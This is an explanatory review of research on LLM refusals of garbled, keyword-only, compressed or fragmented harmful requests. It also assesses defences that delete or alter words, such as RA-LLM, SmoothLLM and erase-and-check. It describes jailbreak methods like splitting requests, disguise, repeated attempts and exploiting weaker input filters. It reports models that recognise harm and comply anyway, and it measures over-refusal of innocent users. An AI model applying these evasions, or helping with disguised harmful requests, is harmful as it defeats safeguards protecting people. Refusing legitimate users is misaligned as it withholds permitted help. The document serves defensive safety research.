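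Kreutz, Perry and Friedrich (2025), in *Data Discovery using LLMs*, watched 32 researchers look for datasets with ChatGPT or Perplexity and found that the researchers wrote in natural language. The paper cites earlier work in which people used key words because they believed the search system could handle nothing else, and lost details such as the period they wanted.

Keyword-only prompts therefore seem to be a minority, but neither study counted them. The 27 per cent of chatbot queries that weren't questions could include full commands such as "Describe French road signs". Both studies also gave people a research task, and users may write more briefly well into a conversation.

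A keyword-only request is weak evidence of malicious intent, even if the form is unusual. If 20 per cent of malicious requests and 5 per cent of innocent ones consisted only of key words, and 1 request in 1,000 were malicious, a keyword-only request would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of being malicious. A filter that rejected all such requests would mainly block people who are in a hurry, find typing difficult or are used to search engines.

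### When to ask the user

When a request is unclear, a model may refuse, answer the most likely reading, or ask for clarification. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. According to the passage quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should usually attempt an answer unless a mistake would be too serious, the request is completely unclear, or the task is too difficult without more information.

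With "fraud expense claims", the model can explain how to detect false claims and say that it has read the request this way. This helps an honest user at once and gives a dishonest one little of use. With "read messages phone", it is better to ask whose messages they are. Someone who wants their own messages needs instructions for signing in to their account on another device. Those instructions are of little use to a jealous partner who falsely claims the messages as their own, unless they have the other person's password.

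Asking works less well when an honest user and a liar would receive the same harmful information. As an invented example, suppose a flagged request has the 4.5 per cent chance of being malicious calculated above. Refusing an innocent user does 1 unit of harm, helping a malicious one does 50, and asking a question does 0.1 in lost time and annoyance.

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.955 × 1 = 0.96 |
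| Answer | 0.045 × 50 = 2.25 |
| Ask, if a lie obtains everything | 0.1 + 2.25 = 2.35 |
| Ask, if a lie obtains a tenth of the harmful help | 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.33 |

Asking the user is the best choice in the last case but the worst in the case before it. If a user could get everything by lying, the developer needs some way to verify the user's role, such as an employer-approved account.

Clarifying questions also become a nuisance if a model asks too many. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions that let the model ask only one question, and only when the missing information would change whether it should answer or refuse. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) scores both a clarifying question and useful help with the innocent reading as appropriate responses to an ambiguous request.

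Asking the user a question is useful only if the model takes the answer into account. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a test of this using conversations where an innocent user's first request sounds harmful. In some conversations the user then explains the purpose, while in others the user only objects or rephrases. Any extra help in the first group should therefore come from the explanation. The students in the cyber defence competition explained their purpose in the first message, and the models refused them more often.

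## Does a model that understands a damaged request refuse it, and what can attackers gain if not?

A model can wrongly refuse an honest student, but it can also help with a harmful request that it has understood correctly. If Jiang's theory of latent intentions is right, refusals learned from plain requests should carry over to damaged ones, but in practice they do so only partly.

No published study seems to have shuffled plainly worded harmful requests, or reduced them to key words, and then counted refusals. Developers of defences that delete words from prompts do count refusals, but they design these defences to leave the harmful request exposed. The best evidence is indirect and comes from requests that keep their content but change form in some other way.

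### Requests compressed into vectors

In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used encoders, which are programs that turn a text into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) that a model reads in place of tokens. Developers train an encoder so that a model can reconstruct the original text from the vectors. Normally only a long document is encoded, and the user's question stays in words. Nguyen and Lin encoded the whole request, so the model had only the vectors to work from.

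They generated 624 prompts, half of them harmful. These included 140 pairs on the same subject with opposite purposes, such as detecting fraud and committing it. They tested the models on half of the prompts and on HarmBench and AdvBench, and another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the models refused, first as ordinary text and then as vectors. ICAE produces a fixed number of vectors, while ARC produces more for longer texts.

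| Model and encoder | New prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.82 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.69 → 20.38 |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.44 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.62 → 90.96 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.51 → 8.97 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.88 → 31.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.15 → 36.54 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.46 → 70.19 |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, though by very different amounts. The models kept answering the safe prompts, except that Llama 2 refused 3.2 per cent of them after compression.

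The judge decided only whether the model had declined, so it counted confused or irrelevant replies as failures to refuse, along with harmful answers. Nguyen and Lin print two replies in which a model gives advice that it withheld when it read the same request as text, so the effect is real. But they give no score for how accurately the harmful prompts survived the encoding, and the model may have failed to refuse some requests because it could no longer understand them.

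### The refusal direction

To find out why refusals fell, Nguyen and Lin looked inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text it has read so far as a list of several thousand numbers, its internal state. A direction is a list of weights, one for each of these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Suppose a state has only two numbers and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The state (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, while (2, −2) scores 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. The first number is the same in both, so a state can keep part of its content even when its score falls.

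*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average state over harmless prompts from its average state over harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's states stopped the model from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Nguyen and Lin instead trained a classifier at each layer to predict, from the state at the last token of an ordinary prompt, whether the model would refuse. They used the classifier's weights as the refusal direction.

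Harmful prompts that a model refused had clearly positive scores when the model read them as text. When it read them as ICAE vectors, their average score dropped below zero, close to the scores of prompts that the model answers. Nguyen and Lin conclude that compression preserves the meaning of a request but moves it away from the direction that triggers refusal.

This explanation fits Mistral, which stopped refusing most harmful prompts, but not Llama 2, which still refused 86 per cent of the compressed harmful prompts even though its scores also fell below zero. Either Llama 2 refuses through some other mechanism, or the classifier, which was trained only on ordinary text, misclassifies the states that vectors produce.

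Their repair gives better evidence. They encoded each training prompt twice, once as written and once with a note added that the request violates safety guidelines. The average difference between the two encodings, Δ, shows how the vectors change when a text contains a reason to refuse. A small classifier estimates the probability p that a given vector carries unsafe content. The method, called Memory Steering, then adjusts each vector before the model reads it:

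new vector = old vector + α × p × Δ

The developer chooses the steering strength, α. At a strength of 2, Mistral refused 57.5 per cent of the compressed HarmBench prompts, the same share as in plain text. On AdvBench it refused 81 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in plain text, so steering can also make a model refuse requests it had originally answered. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero, and a judge rated the steered answers to safe prompts as at least as good as the unsteered ones in 79 to 88 per cent of comparisons. When Nguyen and Lin left out p and adjusted every vector equally, the models, especially Llama 2, refused many safe prompts too.

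Because p separated harmful prompts from safe ones, the vectors must still have contained information about harm, yet the models often didn't refuse.

How far this applies to damaged text is uncertain. All four models are small and old, and Memory Steering works only with encoders that produce a fixed number of vectors. More importantly, safety training uses text, so it doesn't teach models to refuse requests given as vectors. A keyword-only prompt consists of ordinary tokens, many of which also occur in the harmful requests used in training, so a model may refuse harmful keyword-only prompts much more often than compressed ones.

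### Recognising harm without refusing

Models can also represent harm separately from refusal when they read ordinary text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the prompt, after the markers that chat software adds. The states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether it was harmful, whether or not the model then refused it. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

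To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the models' hidden states changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse, but it generally left this answer at no. A model can therefore refuse a request that it would call harmless. It can also comply with a request that it recognizes as harmful, since Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

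However, the two signals usually rise and fall together. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated the signal specific to each of 11 kinds of harm by subtracting what all of them share. They then added these specific signals to harmless prompts in three small models. The signals that most often made a model classify a prompt as harmful were mostly also the ones that most often made it refuse, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. But there were large exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate and harassment raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0 per cent of cases. The signal for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1 per cent of cases.

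A model can also recognize harm too late. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a model that had missed the harm in a prompt often recognized it while writing the harmful answer, but continued anyway. Refusal can also come late simply because models tend not to refuse until a sentence is complete, as Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*.

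### Why refusal covers less than understanding

A language model learns to read from a very wide range of text, including misspelled writing, notes, lists and transcripts. It learns to refuse much later, from far fewer examples, most of which look alike. So it has seen many more ways of expressing a harmful idea than examples of refusing one.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that between 59 and 87 per cent of the user prompts they classified in three public post-training datasets were commands, and the rest were questions. They then put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms and tried each version ten times on each of 16 open models. In the form that worked best against each model, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than with plain commands, depending on the model.

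A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states from the commands identified harmful requests about 70 per cent of the time in every grammatical form. The harm signal was therefore stable, but this doesn't show that it was strong, because 70 per cent isn't much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Klerings and colleagues also found a feature inside Gemma-2-2B that responds to commands and has no obvious connection with harm. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features made it refuse only 18 per cent of those requests. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests it had answered before. The model seems to have learned to refuse when a prompt is both harmful and phrased as an instruction.

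To check whether the training data were responsible, the researchers trained a Llama base model on the same harmful requests, phrased either all as commands or in a mix of forms. With the mixed data, the attack success rate for the form the model was worst at refusing fell from 85 to 8 per cent. The rate for plain commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the model had seen fewer refusals of them. Varied phrasing therefore helps, but developers also have to keep enough plain commands in the training data.

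A single word can trigger refusals in the same way. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the training data contained 256 harmful queries, and only the replies to queries with one word, such as "steal", included an explicit refusal. The model became less willing to answer innocent questions containing that word, while its replies to other questions hardly changed.

Even so, a model doesn't need alarming words to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares AdvBench requests with and without such words, and the refusal rate was 100 per cent for both. These requests still state a harmful aim plainly, which may be why the result is so much better than the one Golchin and Wetter got after rewording such requests to sound innocuous. Because both rates were at the maximum, the test couldn't show whether the words have a small effect.

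Average refusal rates can hide this unevenness. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) worded 370 harmful requests in five ways and gave them to five models. The average refusal rate stayed between 75 and 82 per cent, and when a rewording clearly affected a model's safety, it usually made the model safer. But the models gave a harmful answer to at least one rewording of 5 to 13 per cent of the requests they had handled safely in the original wording. Repeating the original wording five times produced no such changes in the two models checked, so random variation between runs doesn't explain them. Rewording also led to new refusals for 6 to 18 per cent of innocent prompts.

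A damaged prompt differs much more from the training examples than one with changed grammar or wording. That is a reason to expect models to refuse shuffled and keyword-only requests unevenly too, but this is still a prediction.

### Requests in pieces

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct measurement, using requests that a model has to assemble. The study gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, either whole or divided into parts, none of which stated the full request. The models saw the requests both alone and mixed into long stretches of unrelated text. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not fulfil the harmful request. The columns for divided requests average the results from three ways of dividing them.

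| Model | Whole | Divided | Whole, in long text | Divided, in long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 91 | 98 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 35 | 96 | 15 |
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 55 | 95 | 42 |

Misunderstanding the requests can't explain the models' low safety figures, because a model must recover a request to fulfil it. Misunderstanding would raise the figures, since a muddled reply counts as safe. Fu and colleagues also split harmless requests in the same way, and GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed at least 95 per cent of them.

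The models often failed at a different point from the one Zhao and colleagues studied. Fu and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B wrote before answering. When the model was set to reason briefly, in 73 per cent of its replies it pieced the request together and answered without noticing that it was harmful. In another 20 per cent it noticed the harm, added a warning and helped anyway. The model therefore failed more often to recognise harm in a request it had understood than to refuse once it had recognised the harm.

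This experiment put all the parts in one prompt. A user can also spread a request over several messages, as Laban and Hayashi did with harmless instructions. The models they tested often lost track of the conversation, which would hinder a malicious user too. But a model that keeps track can assemble a request that no single message contains, and a filter that checks messages one at a time never checks the whole request.

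### Reasoning before answering

Understanding a disguised request can help a model refuse it as well as comply with it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) shows its early reasoning model o1 receiving a disguised harmful request, with instructions meant to make it comply. In its reasoning, o1 works out what the text says, restates the request in plain English, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and compares the request with OpenAI's policy. It then refuses.

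To teach the model to do this, OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then showed the model the relevant policy alongside each prompt and collected replies whose reasoning referred to the policy. It removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, which taught it to recall the rules unaided. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the policy scored the replies. On public tests, o1 resisted more jailbreak prompts than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones. The disguised request is a single example that OpenAI selected, so it shows that a model can restate such a request and refuse it, but not how often it will.

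When Fu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the share of safe replies to divided requests rose from 27 to 65 to 80 per cent. In GPT-OSS-20B, the share of replies that missed the harm fell from 73 to 13 per cent, so longer reasoning seems to help mainly by making the model more likely to detect the harm in the request it has reassembled.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found much less benefit from reasoning. They trained a classifier on four open reasoning models to predict, from a model's state at the first reasoning token, whether it would finally refuse. The classifier was right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of prompts,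 and no model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering innocent ones.

The two results may be compatible. If a model can judge a request as soon as it has read it, reasoning adds little. If it must first assemble or decode the request, the harm may become apparent only during the reasoning. On this view, reasoning should help with badly damaged harmful prompts but not with lightly damaged ones.

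### The gap between filter and target model

In Jordan's tests, an input filter blocked some of the harmful prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5. Those prompts were intact. With damaged prompts, the attacker's gain depends on how much better the target model reads than the filter. Suppose that a filter blocks every harmful request it understands, and that the target model understands all of those and some others. Then:

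harmful answers = (share the target understands − share the filter understands) × (1 − target's refusal rate)

In a hypothetical set of 100 damaged harmful requests, the target model understands 90, and a filter understands and blocks 60 of those. This leaves 30 that reach the target and that it understands. If the target refuses 80 per cent of them, six obtain a harmful answer. If the unusual form lowers its refusal rate to 40 per cent, 18 do. Replacing the target with a model that understands 98 of the 100 raises the original six to about eight, unless the new model also refuses more often.

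*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Prompt Guard, an input filter built on a model with 86 million parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, about 4,700 times as many. The ratio exaggerates the difference in reading ability, because a filter needs fewer skills than a chat model, but *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) confirms that attackers can exploit that difference.

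Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that better design cannot always close this gap. They assumed that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Under that assumption, for some models and harmful prompts, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the filter doesn't have time to uncover the hidden instruction that the model can recover. The proof uses artificial models, so it shows that such filters can't be guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary filters fail.

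Experienced attackers use disguise. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreak methods collected for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) conceal the text, and most of the 28 came from people who test deployed safeguards. Repetition also helps attackers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that repeated attempts with small random changes eventually got past every leading model tested.

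A request that fails in one form tends to fail in others, so treating attempts as independent overstates an attacker's chance of success. Under that assumption, an attacker with a 6 per cent chance per attempt would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the five wordings in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had been independent, between 26 and 58 per cent of the requests would have received a harmful answer in at least one wording. The actual figures were 12 to 28 per cent.

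Damaging a request can also hinder the attacker. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that noisy spelling made harmful requests harder for the target model to read, and that cleaning up the text made each attempt more likely to succeed. A developer who cleans prompts to help the filter should therefore avoid passing the cleaned version to the target model.

### Closing the gaps

One remedy is a filter that understands prompts as well as the target model does, but running a second model of that size could nearly double the computation needed to process each prompt. Using the target model's own internal state would take less computation. Most services rely on separate guard models, which have no access to that state, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether the target's internal state resembles its states for harmful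 instructions. On one class of jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter filter.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also found patterns in models' internal states that distinguish jailbreak prompts from innocent ones. They then made the model skip the layers where these patterns were strongest. In a Llama model with its safety training removed, this blocked 78 per cent of jailbreak attempts and left the replies to 94 per cent of innocent prompts intact. Because this kind of detector uses the target model's own internal states, attackers can't exploit a difference between what the detector and the target can understand. But it can't help if the target recovers the request and its internal states don't reflect the harm.

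Developers can also train the target to connect harm with refusal. Chua and colleagues measure how closely a model's state points in the harmfulness direction (a) and in the refusal direction (b), on a scale from −1 to 1. For each harmful prompt, their training method imposes a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

The penalty disappears only when both values reach the target m. With m at 0.5, a model that recognises the harm (a = 0.6) but hardly moves towards refusal (b = 0.1) receives a penalty of 0.4. For harmless prompts, the method penalises either value for rising above zero. It also applies the penalties while the model is writing its answer, to catch harm missed in the prompt. Across four kinds of attack, the average success rate against two small models fell to less than a quarter of its original level, and the models refused fewer harmless prompts than before. Attackers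 who adapt to the training might do better.

Other safety training has been worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Fu and colleagues tested two methods designed for reasoning models on a model with 7 billion parameters. The more effective one raised the share of safe replies to divided requests from 34 to 82 per cent, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent.

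Checking the model's answer avoids much of the difficulty of reading the prompt. A useful answer is usually in clear language even when the request is badly damaged, so a filter can judge the answer without knowing exactly what the user typed. The check is weaker when the user also has the model disguise its answer, or when the harm depends on how someone will use innocent-looking text. Ball and colleagues proved that output filters can't be perfect either, even if they use more computation than the target model.

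For requests spread over several messages, the filter has to read the whole conversation. If it starts again from the beginning at every turn, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages over a conversation of 20 equally long messages, instead of 20. Having a stronger model recheck only what a small filter flags would save money, but the stronger model would never receive a harmful request that the small filter failed to understand.

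## How do defences that delete words make use of this ability?

Defenders can also delete words from a prompt on purpose. A jailbreak prompt often works only in its exact wording, but the harmful request inside it stays recognisable after losing some words. Deleting part of the prompt may therefore stop the jailbreak from working and leave a request that the target model recognises and refuses.

How well defences that delete words work depends on how the jailbreak prompt was made. Researchers mostly test them against two kinds. In the first, a program searches for a near-gibberish string that makes the model comply when added to a plainly worded request. In the second, another language model rewords the request as fluent text, revising it until the target model answers. Changing a few characters often disables the added string. The fluent text is harder to disrupt because it keeps most of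 its meaning even with a third of its words missing.

### RA-LLM: random deletion with repeated checks

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, a different group from the one behind Scrambled Bench, use the target model's own refusals as an alarm. Their system, RA-LLM, works in four steps:

1. The target model answers the prompt as usual. If the reply opens with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the user gets a refusal.
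2. Otherwise, the software makes 20 copies of the prompt and deletes a random 30 per cent of the tokens from each.
3. The target model writes the first ten tokens of a reply to each copy, and the software searches them for refusal phrases.
4. If more than 20 per cent of the copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the reply from step 1.

An innocent user never receives an answer to a damaged copy, because the copies serve only as a test.

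A simple calculation shows how much the test depends on recovery. Suppose that a request has four essential words, such as "write", "fake", "doctor" and "note", and that each word has a 30 per cent chance of deletion. Then:

P(all four survive) = 0.7⁴ = 24 per cent

P(at least three survive) = 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 65 per cent

A model that needs only three of the four words recognises about 13 of the 20 copies, while one that needs all four recognises about five. RA-LLM rejects the prompt if the model refuses at least five copies. If each model refuses every copy it recognises, RA-LLM rejects the prompt almost every time with the first model, but only 54 per cent of the time with the second.

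"Fake" matters more than the other three words, though, because the request looks innocent without it. If "fake" has to be among the three remaining words, the share of recognisable copies drops to 55 per cent (11 out of 20), which is still more than enough.

Innocent requests lose words at the same rate. If a request has four essential words, about seven of its 20 copies will be missing at least two of them. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can become "Do you apples?" If the model replies "I'm sorry, I don't understand", the phrase search counts that as a refusal, so the defence needs a model that can guess what a damaged innocent prompt means.

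Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM on two early open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. It reduced the success rate of attack strings optimised for each request from 98.7 to 10.7 per cent on Vicuna and from 96.0 to 6.7 per cent on Guanaco. It reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreak prompts almost as much. It was less effective against fluent prompts that a program had evolved from a handwritten one, and 42 per cent of these still worked on Vicuna.

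With the defence, the benign answering rate on 150 real questions from Bing users fell from 99.3 to 98.7 per cent on Vicuna and from 95.3 to 92.0 per cent on Guanaco. It stayed at 99.3 per cent on GPT-3.5-turbo, the best of the three at understanding text. Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by raising the threshold, but more attacks then succeed. On Vicuna, raising it from 20 to 35 per cent of the copies restored the undefended benign answering rate but increased attack success from 10.7 to 15.3 per cent.

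Cao and colleagues also prove that RA-LLM will reject a jailbreak prompt under certain conditions, but these conditions hardly ever hold. The proof relies on copies that have lost every token of the attack text. It requires that

refusal rate for the request alone > threshold + chance that any attack token survives

where the refusal rate is the share of randomly shortened copies that the model refuses. If the attack text is one token long, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.7, so the model must refuse more than 90 per cent of the copies. With two tokens it exceeds 1.1, which no refusal rate can reach, and added strings often have about 20 tokens. The good results must therefore have another cause, presumably that losing a few tokens is enough to disable most strings.

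The 20 checks make RA-LLM expensive. Their cost is

extra cost = 20 × (0.7 × prompt tokens × input price + 10 × output price)

Cao and colleagues calculate that, at GPT-4's prices, the checks cost 1.25 times as much as the normal exchange for questions of about 23 tokens and replies of about 275. By the same formula, the checks for a 1,000-token prompt would cost more than nine times as much as the normal exchange.

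RA-LLM added only 3.9 seconds to Vicuna's usual 21 on 150 jailbreak prompts, because it stops checking once it has counted enough refusals. It can seldom stop early on an innocent prompt, so most users would wait closer to an extra 9.3 seconds, the time the full set of checks took.

### SmoothLLM: random characters and a vote

The defence in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) alters characters instead of deleting words. It makes several copies of a prompt, often ten, and changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The target model replies in full to every copy, and a judge, which may be another model or a search for set phrases, decides whether each reply is a successful jailbreak. The user receives one of the replies that match the majority verdict.

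If α is the chance that a single copy fails to obtain a harmful answer, the chance that the vote protects the model with N copies is

P(success) = sum from t = N/2 to N of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α at 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. With α at 0.4, it succeeds only 37 per cent of the time, and using 20 copies lowers this to 24 per cent. A vote therefore helps only if most of the damaged copies would already have defeated the attack on their own.

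When SmoothLLM replaced scattered characters in more than six copies of each prompt, the success rate of attacks that add a string to the request fell from 98 per cent on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2 to below 1 per cent on both. Against attacks that reword the prompt, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Unlike RA-LLM, SmoothLLM answers a misspelled version of an innocent user's prompt, which makes the answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5 per cent of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent and Vicuna's from 77.4 to 71.9. A model that reads misspelled text as well as GPT-4 did on Scrambled Bench should lose less accuracy.

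Changing too many characters can also make the defence look worse than it is. When Robey and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the characters and used only a few copies, measured attack success sometimes rose. The model was often replying that the prompt contained "a series of unrelated words and symbols", and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal. RA-LLM's phrase search makes the opposite mistake of counting a failure to understand the prompt as a refusal, which can make that defence look better than it is.

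Robey and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed success rate for their defence. They assume that an added string always works if fewer than k of its characters have changed and always fails otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that attacks don't actually behave this way. It replaces the sharp cut-off with a small probability, estimated from data, that the attack survives k changes. The resulting guarantee is more believable but applies only to the kinds of attack in the data, and the analysis covers only models with 7 billion parameters.

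### Erase-and-check: deletion with a safety filter

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that runs an input filter on each prompt and shortened versions of it, rather than relying on the target model to refuse. In its simplest form, the method checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

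This guarantees protection against some attacks. Suppose the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker adds a string of 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the software blocks the prompt whatever the string contains, even if the string is new. The guarantee doesn't cover longer strings or reworded requests, and it doesn't limit how many innocent prompts the software blocks.

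The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. Llama 2, acting as the filter, recognised 92 per cent of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained as a classifier, recognised all 120 of its test requests. However, they had trained it on other AdvBench requests, which are repetitive and openly harmful, so the guarantee would probably be weaker for subtler requests.

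With a limit of 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version let through 97 per cent of a set of safe prompts written by ChatGPT, and the DistilBERT version let through 98 per cent.

An attacker could also put the added tokens somewhere other than the end. Extending the guarantee to these cases requires far more checks, as the figures show for a 40-token prompt with a limit of 20 deletions.

| Position of the added tokens | What the software deletes | Versions to check |
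|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every combination of up to 20 tokens | About 619 billion |

For scattered tokens, even the fast DistilBERT filter took 28 seconds per prompt with a limit of six.

Every extra version checked is also another chance to block an innocent prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of texts, and its errors were independent, it would block 10 per cent of innocent prompts after 21 checks and 95 per cent after 611. The real increase is smaller, because the versions of one prompt are similar and the filter tends to classify them the same way. Still, Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when they deleted blocks from anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT's accuracy fell less, probably because its training data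 included fragments of safe prompts labelled as safe.

Some of these false alarms happen because deleting words removes the context that makes a request harmless. One of the checks shortens "Write a fake doctor's note for a scene in my novel" to "Write a fake doctor's note", which a good filter should flag.

Kumar and colleagues also describe faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts, and it detected more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts with added strings, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. The random sample would include the exact original request only about 30 per cent of the time, so removing part of the added string was usually enough. Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the classifier's harm score. After nine deletions, it detected 94 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged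 fewer than 4 per cent of the safe ones.

### IBProtector: learning which words to keep

Random deletion removes useful words as readily as useless ones. In IBProtector, Liu and colleagues instead train a small model, the extractor, to choose which tokens to keep. "IB" stands for information bottleneck, a principle for finding the most compact version of a signal that still serves its purpose. If X is the original prompt, S the shortened prompt and Y the desired reply, the aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

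α × I(X; S) − I(Y; S)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. The first term favours a short prompt, since a prompt that has lost most of its content reveals little about the original. The second favours a sufficient prompt, one from which the target model can still produce the desired reply, which is a refusal for a jailbreak prompt and the answer for an ordinary question. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

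Mutual information is too hard to calculate for long texts, so Liu and colleagues use penalties that approximate it. The extractor assigns each token a probability p of surviving. The software then draws a mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which tokens stay. Three penalties train the extractor:

- The sufficiency penalty rises when the masked prompt makes the desired reply less likely, or when the target model's predictions of that reply differ from those it makes with the full prompt.
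- The compactness penalty for each token is p × ln(p ÷ r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − r)), where r is the intended share of surviving tokens, normally 0.5.
- The continuity penalty is the sum of the changes in p from each token to the next, divided by the number of tokens.

With r at 0.5, a token with a survival probability of 0.5 adds no compactness penalty, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 each add 0.37. The penalty therefore discourages near-certain deletion and near-certain retention equally, so the extractor should assign probabilities close to 0 or 1 only to tokens that affect the reply.

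The continuity penalty discourages broken-up fragments. Six tokens with survival probabilities of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 have one change between neighbours, so the penalty is 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17. If the probabilities alternate between 1 and 0, there are five changes and the penalty is 0.83. Varying the weight of this penalty made little difference to the results. Lowering r had a much larger effect, reducing both attack success and how often benign prompts were answered.

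Masked tokens are replaced with full stops instead of being deleted because training calculates how a small change at each position would affect the reply, so every position must contain something. No token is completely meaningless to a language model, and the choice of filler affects the results. Using random tokens instead of full stops cut the success rate of reworded prompts against Llama 2 from 16.7 to 1.7 per cent, but it also cut the share of innocent questions the model answered from 97.0 to 67.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between fillers, but their test compared only the fillers' rankings, and a 30-point gap over 230 innocent questions is far too large to be chance.

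One of the paper's examples is a quiz question about an American food made from small pieces of fried or baked cornmeal bread. The extractor reduced "ingredients" to "redients" and "peppers" to "ppers", and replaced several other words with full stops. The model still gave the correct answer, hush puppies, and its reply mentioned bell peppers, so it had also recovered "peppers".

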